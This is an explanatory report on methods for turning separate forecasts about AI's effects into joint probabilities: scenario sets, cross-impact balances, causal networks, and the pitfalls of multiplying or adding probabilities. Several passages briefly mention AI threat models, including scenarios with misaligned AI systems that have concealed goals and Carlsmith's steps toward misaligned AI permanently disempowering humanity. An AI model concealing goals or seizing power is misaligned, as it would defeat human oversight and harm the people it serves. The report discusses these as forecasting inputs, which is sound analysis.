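Historical data show what happened to inequality, growth and government performance at the same time, which most surveys don't, but there is little relevant history. The richest 10% of American households held 62.7% of wealth in 1985 and 73.2% in 2013–14, according to Karger and colleagues, and labour force participation has fallen over the past two decades. Series that drift in one direction for years are usually strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. Comparing changes from one decade to the next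 avoids much of this problem, but leaves only four or five observations since 1980.

Using many countries provides more data. Climate researchers have done this to project inequality and governance through the rest of the century. They work with five "shared socioeconomic pathways", storylines about how societies might develop, such as a shift to sustainable growth or rivalry between regions. Each pathway has its own projections of population, education and economic output. Researchers estimate from past data how the quality of government varies with factors such as income and education, then apply that relationship to the income and education in each pathway. They project income inequality in a similar way.

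An AI forecaster could borrow the method by writing a few pathways for AI, each with its own growth and employment figures, and using historical relationships to estimate governance in each. That would keep her from accidentally combining a rich country's schools with a very poor country's civil service. Like the climate pathways, hers would still need probabilities.

This method can exaggerate dependence if she uses only the central projections. Suppose education has a correlation of 0.5 with good governance and −0.5 with inequality, and is the only link between them. The true correlation between governance and inequality is 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25. But if she projects both from education with a linear formula, the two projections have a correlation of −1. To correct this, she has to add back the variation that education doesn't explain. Otherwise she may count bad governance and high inequality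 as two separate warnings about a pathway, when she derived both from its poor schooling.

A more serious problem is that AI may change the historical relationship. Economists call a version of this the Lucas critique: a pattern that held under one policy may break when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour. Across countries, higher income has generally gone with better government, but that pattern may not hold if AI raises income in a way that has few precedents.

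The forecaster can ask why national wealth and good government were correlated in the past. Rich countries can afford trained officials and good computer systems, and AI wouldn't take that advantage away. Their governments also have a reason to serve workers because they need taxes from them, but AI could weaken that reason. And some countries became rich because they were well governed, so their history is weak evidence about a country that becomes rich by using AI developed elsewhere. She might then keep part of the correlation and discard the rest. This won't give her a precise number, but it is better than assuming that the whole correlation will survive.

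A combination of outcomes can also look more familiar than it is when each outcome has its own precedent. Karger and colleagues point out historical parallels for the economists' forecasts under rapid progress. Growth would be close to that of the post-war boom, which averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. Labour force participation would return to levels from before women entered the workforce in large numbers. The richest 10% would own 80% of wealth, which Karger and colleagues say last happened in 1939. These parallels come from different periods, so they don't show that an economy with all three features would behave like the economy in any of those periods.

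Survey forecasts also depend partly on historical data. The survey displayed historical graphs prominently while people made their forecasts, and its authors suspect that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Economists also cited historical trends and the slow spread of electricity to explain why they expected modest growth. If the survey results match a historical correlation, some of that agreement exists because respondents drew on the same history.

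## Turning the links into scenarios and joint probabilities

Estimates for six pairs of variables don't determine a joint forecast. Four yes-or-no variables can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and a forecaster has to decide which combinations to consider and how probable each one is. She can describe a few futures in detail, score how strongly the variables reinforce one another, or build a causal network with probabilities. She could start with the sets of AI scenarios that governments and think tanks already publish.

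### How scenario sets choose their futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that policymakers can test their plans against. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
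| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Distribution" here means how many companies and countries develop leading AI systems, and doesn't directly concern income. Capability measures the pace of AI progress up to 2030, which is different from takeoff speed. In Slow Burn, for instance, progress slows after 2028, but the Government Office for Science warns that a slowdown could make it more likely that sudden breakthroughs surprise institutions later.

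The method comes from an earlier edition that the office developed in 2023. That edition had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this approach but has entirely rewritten scenarios and six uncertainties with five levels each. That allows 15,625 combinations, or more than 3,000 per scenario.

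The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also has five scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. In the Plateau scenario, AI runs into technical limits, and the result is either a calm period of useful, widely available tools or a wave of automated hacking.

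CFG based this simple layout on a longer list of 25 possible drivers of AI's future, which it cut to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into ten narratives, and revised the narratives after feedback from 20 experts.

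CFG chose its nine questions to be as causally independent of one another as possible. This is a sensible way to avoid listing one driver twice, but it can remove the variables that a forecaster most wants to predict. CFG left out job loss, for example, because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. In 2026 the Government Office for Science instead made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. The second approach is better for forecasting incomes, and including dependent variables does no harm as long as the forecast represents their dependence.

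### What a missing combination implies

Neither team gives probabilities for its scenarios. The Government Office for Science puts them outside the scope of its work, and CFG considered including them but decided not to. But a reader who treats either set of scenarios as complete still accepts some strong claims about probability.

Take-Off is the only one of the five British scenarios with the highest capability score, and it also includes misaligned systems, an arms race and mass displacement of workers. Anyone who treats the five as a full list of possible futures therefore assigns zero probability to very capable AI with little displacement or with strong international cooperation.

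If she also treats the five scenarios as equally likely, the correlation between capability and labour displacement is 0.76. This figure reflects the search for varied scenarios as well as beliefs about the world, so it is not simply an estimate of how strongly the two depend on each other. It also depends heavily on one score. If Take-Off had a displacement score of 2 instead of 5, the correlation would be only 0.10.

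Comparisons within the set are more useful. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but displacement is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. The office evidently believes that capability alone doesn't determine what happens to jobs. But the two scenarios also differ in adoption, market concentration and international cooperation, so we can't tell from them which of these matters most.

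The office says it assumes that more capable AI generally leads to more adoption, but it acknowledges that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low and so limit displacement. Moll and Imas expect something close to this, yet none of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption.

The scenarios also leave out any UK government intervention so that officials can use them to test policies. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, income tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises. A forecaster can use this as an account of how displacement would strain a government, but not as evidence that the government would fail to respond, because the scenarios exclude any response.

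CFG gives reasons for its exclusions, which makes its claims about dependence easier to examine. It argues that an arms race between the United States and China is unrealistic without automated AI research, because AI would not become a high enough security priority. This effectively gives an arms race zero probability unless AI can do much of the research. That seems too strong, since governments might start a race years before anyone automates research because they *expect* it to happen.

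CFG excludes other futures for reasons unrelated to their probability. It omits those in which anyone can download powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. (The codes printed beside this rule describe the reverse case, so this report relies on CFG's explanation instead.) As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% probability that powerful models are downloadable and misused on a large scale, and a 20% probability that they are downloadable but not misused on that scale. The probability of large-scale misuse given downloadable models is then one in three, but someone who read only the published scenarios would conclude that it was certain.

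A forecaster can check for such problems by listing every combination of the variables she cares about and marking the ones missing from a scenario set. She then labels each gap as impossible, improbable or uninteresting, and assigns zero probability only to the impossible ones. Expert reviewers can also spot missing combinations. CFG's team first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers pointed out that it could settle into a long standoff, and the final version includes both endings.

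### Scoring how the variables support one another

Experts can't judge hundreds of combinations by intuition. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart published in 2006, uses a computer for part of the work. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) recommends it for systems that are too complex to think through unaided and too vaguely understood to simulate. It is typically used in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page by ZIRIUS, the institute that developed the method.

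As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts first list the variables and the states each could take. They then score how far each state promotes or hinders every state of the other variables. Finally, software tests all the combinations and keeps those whose states support one another.

The running example is small enough to work through by hand. The scores below are invented and range from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

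| If this is true | Concentrated income | Failing institutions | Loss of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Takeoff is not fast | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Income is concentrated | | +2 | +1 |
| Income is not concentrated | | −2 | −2 |
| Institutions fail | 0 | | +1 |
| Institutions cope | 0 | | −2 |

Each score also applies to the opposite outcome with its sign reversed, so a fast takeoff scores −2 for income that is *not* concentrated. Loss of meaning has no row because it affects nothing else in this version.

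To test a combination, the forecaster adds up the scores for each variable and checks whether the total favours the state assumed for that variable. Suppose takeoff is fast but everything else goes well. This combination fails because it assumes income is not concentrated, while the total for concentrated income is +2. If takeoff is fast and everything else goes badly, the combination passes because the totals favour all three assumed states, with +2 for concentrated income, +3 for failing institutions and +2 for loss of meaning.

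The only other combination that passes is the one in which all four variables go well, with totals of −2, −3 and −4. The remaining 14 all contain a contradiction. In the two that pass, knowing the speed of takeoff is enough to predict the other three variables, so the method has turned the moderate dependence described by the individual scores into perfect dependence. Weimer-Jehle discusses such "bipolar" results among the challenges of using the method in practice.

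### An applied case: the Polycrisis Core Model

The Cascade Institute has used cross-impact balances on a much larger scale. In *Polycrisis Core Model*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) examine how 11 global systems might fit together in 2040. The systems include the economy, type of government, inequality, conflict, climate and information technology. Each has three to five possible states, which make 4.05 million combinations. The team entered more than 1,800 scores, based on data, published studies and expert knowledge.

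Only 11 of the 4.05 million combinations were fully self-consistent. Nine are variations on Illiberal Decline, a scenario with low growth, high inequality and violent conflict. One, Mad Max, is a general collapse. The last, Hope, combines strong democracy, low inequality and rapid technical progress in food and energy.

Two of the 11 systems are close to variables in this report. All ten bad scenarios have high inequality both within and between countries, and none has strong democracy. The good scenario has low inequality and strong democracy. The consistency test may again have exaggerated a real tendency, this time for inequality and weak democracy to go together, since the world has had unequal democracies for a long time. The type of government is also an imperfect measure of institutional capacity, since an autocracy can be good at meeting deadlines. The model doesn't include takeoff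 speed or people's sense of meaning. Its nearest equivalent to AI progress is whether the rollout of information technology is limited, managed or unmanaged.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that the 11 consistent scenarios are "the world's most probable futures" because each is a combination that reinforces itself. To compare them, the team took each inconsistent combination and corrected it step by step until it settled into a consistent one. Over three million combinations settled into Illiberal Decline, about half a million into Mad Max and about 11,000 into Hope.

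These counts aren't probabilities, because the procedure counts every combination equally. In the running example, the same procedure assigns all eight combinations with a fast takeoff to the all-bad scenario and all eight without one to the all-good scenario. Each scenario gets half the combinations, even if a forecaster gives fast takeoff a 30% chance. The counts also depend on how finely the analysts divide each variable. Splitting "illiberal democracy" into two types would add hundreds of thousands of combinations to the model without changing anything in the world.

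In the Polycrisis Core Model, a larger score indicates more confidence that an influence exists, so a weak but well-documented influence could outscore a powerful one that researchers have barely studied. The calculation also treats a zero the same way whether there is no influence, opposing influences cancel out, or the team was too uncertain to judge.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues believe that errors in their scores will mostly cancel out. That would be reasonable if the errors were independent, but one team produced all the scores. If its members overestimate how closely democracy and equality go together, many scores will be wrong in the same direction. They acknowledge that their values influence their judgements, and they plan to publish the full matrix with a justification for every score so that others can substitute their own.

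### A causal network for the running example

A causal network keeps the mixed combinations and gives each one a probability. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which published a summary in 2022, mapped the main hypotheses in debates about AI catastrophes as a network and built software that could accept probabilities for them. It dealt with catastrophic risks, so it is more useful here as a precedent than as a source of numbers.

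In the running example, arrows lead from fast takeoff (F) to concentrated income (C) and to failing institutions (W, for a weak institutional response). Further arrows lead from C to W, and from both C and W to loss of meaning (M). Each variable needs a probability for every combination of the variables that point to it. All of these probabilities are invented:

| Event | Condition | Probability |
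|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (F) | None | 30% |
| Concentrated income (C) | F | 70% |
| | No F | 30% |
| Failing institutions (W) | F and C | 70% |
| | F only | 40% |
| | C only | 50% |
| | Neither | 20% |
| Loss of meaning (M) | C and W | 60% |
| | C or W, but not both | 30% |
| | Neither | 10% |

At the start of this report, the forecaster simply gave each of the four risks a 30% chance. From now on, only fast takeoff has a probability of its own, and the other three marginal probabilities follow from the tables. For concentrated income, the calculation is

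P(C) = 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%

The same multiplication gives the probability of each combination of takeoff, income and institutions. For example, the probability that all three go badly is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7%.

| Takeoff | Income | Institutions | Probability | Loss of meaning in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Concentrated | Fail | 14.7% | 60% |
| Fast | Concentrated | Cope | 6.3% | 30% |
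| Fast | Not concentrated | Fail | 3.6% | 30% |
| Fast | Not concentrated | Cope | 5.4% | 10% |
| Not fast | Concentrated | Fail | 10.5% | 60% |
| Not fast | Concentrated | Cope | 10.5% | 30% |
| Not fast | Not concentrated | Fail | 9.8% | 30% |
| Not fast | Not concentrated | Cope | 39.2% | 10% |

Adding the four rows in which institutions fail gives P(W) = 38.6%. Multiplying the last two columns in every row and adding up the results gives P(M) = 28.6%.

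Now suppose the forecaster learns that takeoff was fast. She drops the bottom four rows and divides the probabilities in the top four by 0.3, so that they add up to 100%. The chance that income is concentrated *and* institutions fail rises from 25.2% to 49%, and the probability of a loss of meaning becomes

0.49 × 0.6 + 0.21 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 41.1%

Learning that takeoff was fast raised her probability of a loss of meaning from 28.6% to 41.1%, even though no arrow connects the two directly. If she had learned that takeoff was not fast, the probability would have fallen to 23.3%.

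The size of this update depends on numbers that are probably too high. The tables give concentrated income a 70% chance after a fast takeoff and 30% otherwise. With an assumed spread of six percentage points, the economists' forecasts suggested about 31% with rapid AI progress and 11% without it. Using those figures instead, learning that takeoff was fast would raise the probability of a loss of meaning from 20.7% to only 28.2%.

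The network also shows how many futures the cross-impact scores eliminated. The all-good and all-bad combinations are the two most probable of the 16, but their combined probability is only 44%. The probability that people lose their sense of meaning is 28.6%, and the all-bad combination accounts for 8.8 points of it. The rest, more than two thirds, comes from mixed futures, such as a slow takeoff with concentrated income. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) raises a similar objection. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that won't be too low, even if it may be too high, so the paper calls cross-impact methods without probabilities problematic for risk assessment and develops a version that includes probabilities.

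### Predicting the effect of a policy

Because the arrows represent causes, the forecaster can also estimate the effect of an intervention. Suppose takeoff is fast, but Congress has already given agencies enough staff to guarantee that they cope. The probability that income is concentrated is still 70%, so the probability of a loss of meaning is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 24%, down from 41.1%.

If she *observes* that agencies coped after a fast takeoff, the probability is lower, at 20.8%. Concentrated income would have made agencies more likely to fail, so their success is some evidence that income did not become concentrated. Guaranteeing their success gives no such evidence, so using the observed figure to evaluate the staffing policy would slightly overstate its benefit.

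These answers depend on the direction of the arrows. The forecaster could reverse the arrow between income and institutions and recalculate the tables so that the eight probabilities stayed the same. This would change her predictions about the effects of policies but not the predictions she makes from news.

The arrow from income to institutions also has a problem with dates, because the running example measures the labour share in 2040 but missed deadlines over the previous five years. Income in 2040 can't affect a deadline in 2037, so the arrow has to represent a concentration of income that was already under way. The network also leaves out influences in the opposite direction, such as strong institutions slowing AI down. To include these, the forecaster would have to add the same variables at earlier dates, as in the dated network for inequality and institutions.

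### The missing arrow from speed to meaning

Leaving out an arrow also makes an assumption. Without an arrow from F to M, takeoff speed affects people's sense of meaning only through income and institutions. Under this assumption, if the labour share holds up and agencies meet their deadlines, people are just as likely to keep their sense of purpose whether AI overtakes the best human experts in eighteen months or in thirty years.

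That is hard to believe. In the British Take-Off scenario, even people who still have jobs almost always approve AI recommendations that they struggle to understand, and most people can no longer contribute much through mental work. Workers might lose their sense of purpose while still drawing a salary. Some effects on personal life may not depend much on speed, though. Many young people rely on AI companions in Take-Off, but also in Slow Burn, where AI is least capable.

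Using yes-or-no variables is another reason to include an arrow from takeoff speed to meaning. Income counts as concentrated if the labour share has fallen by at least ten percentage points, so falls of 11 and 25 points both count. A fast takeoff makes the larger fall more likely, so knowing the speed would help to predict meaning even if speed affected meaning only through income. Dividing income into three or four levels would reduce this problem.

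To add the arrow, the forecaster replaces each probability in the table for M with two, one for a fast takeoff and one for a slower takeoff. Suppose she thinks a fast takeoff directly raises the probability of a loss of meaning by ten percentage points in every case. She can include this in two ways, which give different answers.

If her original figures described a world without a fast takeoff, she adds ten points to each when takeoff is fast. This raises the probability of a loss of meaning given a fast takeoff from 41.1% to 51.1%, and the marginal probability from 28.6% to 31.6%.

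But she may have arrived at her original figures without specifying the speed. When she judged that people would lose their sense of meaning in 60% of cases with concentrated income and failing institutions, she was probably imagining a mixture of fast and slower takeoffs. According to the network, 58% of those cases involve a fast takeoff. Her 60% is then an average that already includes part of the direct effect, and adding the full ten points would count that part twice. She should place the two new figures on either side of the old one, at about 64% for a fast takeoff and 54% otherwise:

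0.58 × 64% + 0.42 × 54% = 60%

After she does the same for the other three cases, the marginal probability stays at 28.6%, and the probability given a fast takeoff is 46.9%. A forecaster should therefore check what she assumed when she chose the existing numbers before she adds an arrow.

The extra arrow raises the number of probabilities to estimate from 11 to 15. Without it, the network needs one for F, two for C and four each for W and M. With it, M needs eight. Estimating the 16 combinations directly also takes 15 probabilities, since they add up to 100% and the last follows from the rest. A complete network therefore saves no estimates, although its questions may still be easier to answer. It is easier to estimate how often institutions would fail after a fast takeoff with concentrated income than to estimate directly the chance that three things will go badly and one well.

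### Choosing a method

| Method | What the forecaster supplies | What she gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario set | Uncertainties, judgement and a way to select | A few detailed futures | No probabilities, and gaps that readers may mistake for impossibilities |
| Cross-impact balances | A score for each pair of states | Every self-consistent combination | Discards mixed futures and exaggerates dependence |
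| Causal network | Arrows and conditional probabilities | Joint probabilities, updates and effects of policies | Needs many numbers, and can't contain loops |

For four variables, a causal network is the least demanding numerical method. In the running example it needs 11 probabilities, while a full cross-impact matrix needs 48 scores. With more variables, the network can become more demanding than the matrix. In the Polycrisis Core Model, every system can influence every other, and a table of probabilities for all the combinations would have over four million entries, compared with about 1,800 scores in a matrix. A network of that size is practical only if it leaves out most of the possible arrows.

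Cross-impact balances also handle loops, such as the one between inequality and institutions, without having to separate the variables by date as a network does. The software only has to check whether the states of the two variables support each other.

Adding up scores misses interactions between influences. In the running example, either concentrated income or failing institutions alone raises the probability of a loss of meaning from 10% to 30%. Together they raise it to 60%, but adding their separate effects would give only 50%. The network has a separate probability for each combination, so it can include the extra ten points. Weimer-Jehle handles such interactions by using a different matrix for each context.

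Yes-or-no tables and short lists of states may be too imprecise when a variable is a quantity, such as how far the labour share falls. The forecaster could then use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions with a chosen amount of dependence.

Forecasters can also use one method to correct another. *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* applies cross-impact balances to a published set of environmental scenarios to test whether the storylines are consistent and whether the set omits important futures. Someone could do the same with the British and CFG sets, neither of which comes with a matrix of scores. Scenario storylines can also suggest arrows for a network. For example, the falling tax revenue in Transformation Economy is a reason to draw an arrow from income to institutions.

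A network can also limit how much probability a vivid scenario receives. Suppose the forecaster adapts the Take-Off scenario to the United States in 2040. The scenario includes a fast takeoff and concentrated income, which have a joint probability of 21% in the running example. It also includes an arms race and AI systems with concealed goals. Unless both of these are certain given the first two, the whole scenario must have a probability below 21%, however plausible each step sounds.

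## Double-counting when probabilities are multiplied or added

People without a causal network often have only a list of separate probabilities, which they multiply or add. In the running example, with its invented numbers, the list is 30% for fast takeoff, 42% for concentrated income, 38.6% for failing institutions and 28.6% for loss of meaning. Multiplying these gives the probability that all four happen, provided they are independent:

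0.3 × 0.42 × 0.386 × 0.286 = 1.4%

But in the network each bad outcome makes others more likely, so the correct calculation uses the conditional probabilities from its tables:

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.8%

Assuming independence makes the worst case look less than a sixth as likely as it is.

The same assumption exaggerates the probability that at least one of the four happens, which is 100% minus the probability that none of them does. With independence, the answer is

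1 − 0.7 × 0.58 × 0.614 × 0.714 = 82.2%

In the network, it is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64.7%

Good outcomes also make one another more likely, so the chance of avoiding all four problems is 35%, about twice what independence implies.

Adding the four probabilities gives 139%, which can't be the probability of anything. It does have a meaning, though. It is the average *number* of bad outcomes, 1.39, and this average is correct whether or not the outcomes are dependent. Dependence only changes how the outcomes cluster:

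| Number of bad outcomes | In the network | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 18% |
| 1 | 23% | 39% |
| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 15% | 11% |
| 4 | 9% | 1% |

A government that assumed these problems were independent would expect and plan for one or two of them. It would estimate the chance of three or more at 12%, while the estimate from the network is 24%.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

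The calculation that gave 8.8% is an example of the *chain rule*:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The rule holds for any events in any order. Starting with loss of meaning and working back through income and institutions to takeoff gives 28.6% × 70.4% × 75% × 58.3%, which is also 8.8%. But most people would find it easier to judge what would follow from a fast takeoff than how likely one was, given the other three outcomes.

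Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks forecasters shouldn't estimate an outcome's probability by listing the stages leading to it, giving each a probability, and multiplying them. He coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for getting a very small number this way. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that a determined person can make almost any prediction look unlikely with this method, including ones that come true.

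A well-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying these gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's narrower criticism is that by late March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's reasoning implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

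The gap is large, though the comparison is a little unfair to Silver because traders in March also knew how comfortably Trump had won the early stages. The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose – or just data pundits?* calls the nomination "near-inevitable" by early February, though that was easier to say in hindsight. Silver conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

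A common cause can explain how someone could be right about every stage and wrong about the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a one-in-three chance that a candidate is strong and has a 90% chance at every stage. Otherwise he is weak and has a 30% chance at every stage. Considered on its own, each stage then has a probability of 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 50%. But the probability that he passes all six is

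1/3 × 0.9⁶ + 2/3 × 0.3⁶ = 17.8%

This is eleven times as high as 1.6%, because each success is evidence that the candidate is strong. The chain rule needs the probabilities in this table, which rise as the evidence accumulates:

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, given success so far | 50% | 66% | 79% | 86% | 89% | 90% |

After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 79%, close to what the markets said about Trump.

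People find it hard to assign such high probabilities to the later stages in advance. Arbital suggests that we change our minds less when we imagine a surprise than when it happens. A market price of 75% in March corresponded to something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then survive the convention. Without the market, those figures might have sounded overconfident. Many people prefer probabilities nearer the middle, and multiplying enough of them can make anything look unlikely. Twelve stages at 90% each multiply to 28%. For the product to be 90%, each stage would need a probability of about 99.1%.

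The other common fault is to treat an optional step as a required one. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage. In the running example, a forecaster who multiplied the probabilities along the path from fast takeoff through concentrated income and failing institutions to a loss of meaning would get 8.8%. She would leave out the mixed futures, which bring the total to 28.6%.

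### Whether to stop multiplying

Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends it. Kaufman has a personal interest, because he had estimated how likely cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) was to work, and Yudkowsky had called that estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

Kaufman replies that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought simulating a person was unlikely to cost too much, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also considered other routes, but gave physical revival without a computer simulation less than a 0.1% chance of success. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough. His first version also had so many categories for "other"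 problems that these alone implied a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

Kaufman argues that two bad examples don't discredit a method that businesses use all the time. To predict how many people will buy something, a company estimates the proportion who get through each step of a "conversion funnel" and multiplies those proportions. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

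Conversion funnels are good evidence that the formula works with measured probabilities, but weaker evidence that it works with guesses. An online shop can measure what share of people who fill a basket go on to pay, which is the conditional probability the formula needs. Nobody has data on how often agencies fail after a fast takeoff with concentrated income, so a forecaster has to imagine that world to estimate the probability. Silver seems to have made his mistake at this step.

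Someone who gives up on the method, as Yudkowsky proposes, and simply states a 5% chance of a loss of meaning still relies on beliefs about takeoff, incomes and institutions, but nobody can check them. A better remedy is to ask before each step what the world must be like for the earlier steps to have happened. For example, if agencies are to cope after a fast takeoff and a collapse in the labour share, they must be unusually capable, and that capability would also help them in the next crisis. The forecaster can then compare the product of the step probabilities with a direct estimate of the same scenario. If the product is 1% and the direct estimate is 10%, at least one of them is wrong.

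### Routes that overlap

Lists of routes to a bad outcome invite the opposite mistake. People might lose their sense of meaning because they lose their jobs, because they feel politically powerless, or because their culture changes too fast. If only one of these could ever happen, the forecaster could add up the three probabilities. Otherwise she has to use *inclusion-exclusion*. For two events, the formula is

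P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The sum counts cases with both events twice, and the last term removes the extra copy. With three events, she subtracts the overlap of each pair and then adds back the cases with all three, which she has by then removed completely. With four, she also subtracts the cases with all four. In the running example, the six pairs have a total probability of 116.1% and the four triples 50.4%. The probability of at least one bad outcome is then

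139.2% − 116.1% + 50.4% − 8.8% = 64.7%

which matches the earlier result.

A common cause makes routes overlap more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast takeoff has a 30% probability. Each of the three routes to a loss of meaning has a 50% chance of happening if takeoff is fast and a 10% chance if it isn't, so each has an overall probability of 22%. This table compares three ways of combining them:

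| Method | Chance that at least one route happens |
|---|---|
| Add the probabilities | 66% |
| Assume the routes are independent | 52.5% |
| Include the common cause | 45.2% |

The simplest way to get the last figure is to handle each case separately. If takeoff is fast, at least one route happens with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If it isn't, the probability is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The average, weighted by the chance of each case, is

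0.3 × 87.5% + 0.7 × 27.1% = 45.2%

This avoids having to estimate every overlap, but it works only if fast takeoff is the routes' sole connection.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how slightly overestimating each item on a long list of mutually exclusive routes can make the total far too high. Ten routes with a true probability of 3% each add up to 30%, but someone who gives each 5% gets 50%. The post says that people rarely do this sum explicitly, and more often call the case for a conclusion "disjunctive", meaning that there are many ways for the conclusion to be true, and let the reader overestimate the total. If the routes overlap, adding their probabilities also double-counts the overlap, so the total is too high even when every individual estimate is correct.

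Kaufman gives a simple test of whether the probabilities in a list fit the overall probability. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 50% chance of war, a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. These numbers are consistent only if the country would fight both or neither. If she thinks it might fight only one, she has to lower the probability of war with Russia or with China, or raise the overall probability of war.

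### Mixing up respondents' answers

Surveys that ask many people about the same chain can add a further complication. In 2022, Bates entered *Dissolving AI Risk* in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15%. He put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The debate that followed shows how much a forecast can depend on how the forecaster combines the numbers, even when nobody disputes the numbers.

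Bates used a 2021 model by Joe Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, including whether AI is hard to align with human intentions and whether a misaligned system could permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith multiplied his own probabilities for the steps and got about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. One of these synthetic forecasts might combine Alice's view of alignment with Bob's view of whether humans could contain the AI.

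Bates borrowed this procedure from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. It represents uncertainty about each step, which matters because a high probability for one step can't offset a low one for another. If four steps are at 60% and a fifth is at 10%, their product is about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% wouldn't raise it. Just over half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

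A commenter objected that the procedure breaks up people's opinions. If one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each 99%, their overall forecasts are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, only one forecast in 32 will come entirely from one person, and the average falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Neither person holds the views in the other forecasts, which are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others.

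Bates agreed that this was the strongest objection to his method and replied with a matrix of the correlations between answers to different steps. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, and more of the correlation was positive than negative, which he accepted as some evidence that people are generally optimistic or pessimistic. But most of the correlation involved the alignment step. He had also tried merging the steps that seemed most closely linked, and still found low-risk results common. He concluded that treating the answers as independent was reasonable.

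Small correlations can matter more than a matrix suggests, however, because six steps make 15 pairs. If the logarithms of the answers have the same variance at every step and each pair of them has a correlation of only 0.2, the logarithm of the product has twice the variance it would have without correlation. Very low and very high forecasts then become more common. Bates considered the spread of the results more important than his headline figure.

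Another commenter suggested a more direct test, which was to multiply each person's own six answers and compare the results with the mixed ones. Bates did this:

| | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Bates calculated the *geometric mean of odds* by converting the *n* forecasts to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back to a probability. The comparison is approximate because some respondents skipped questions.

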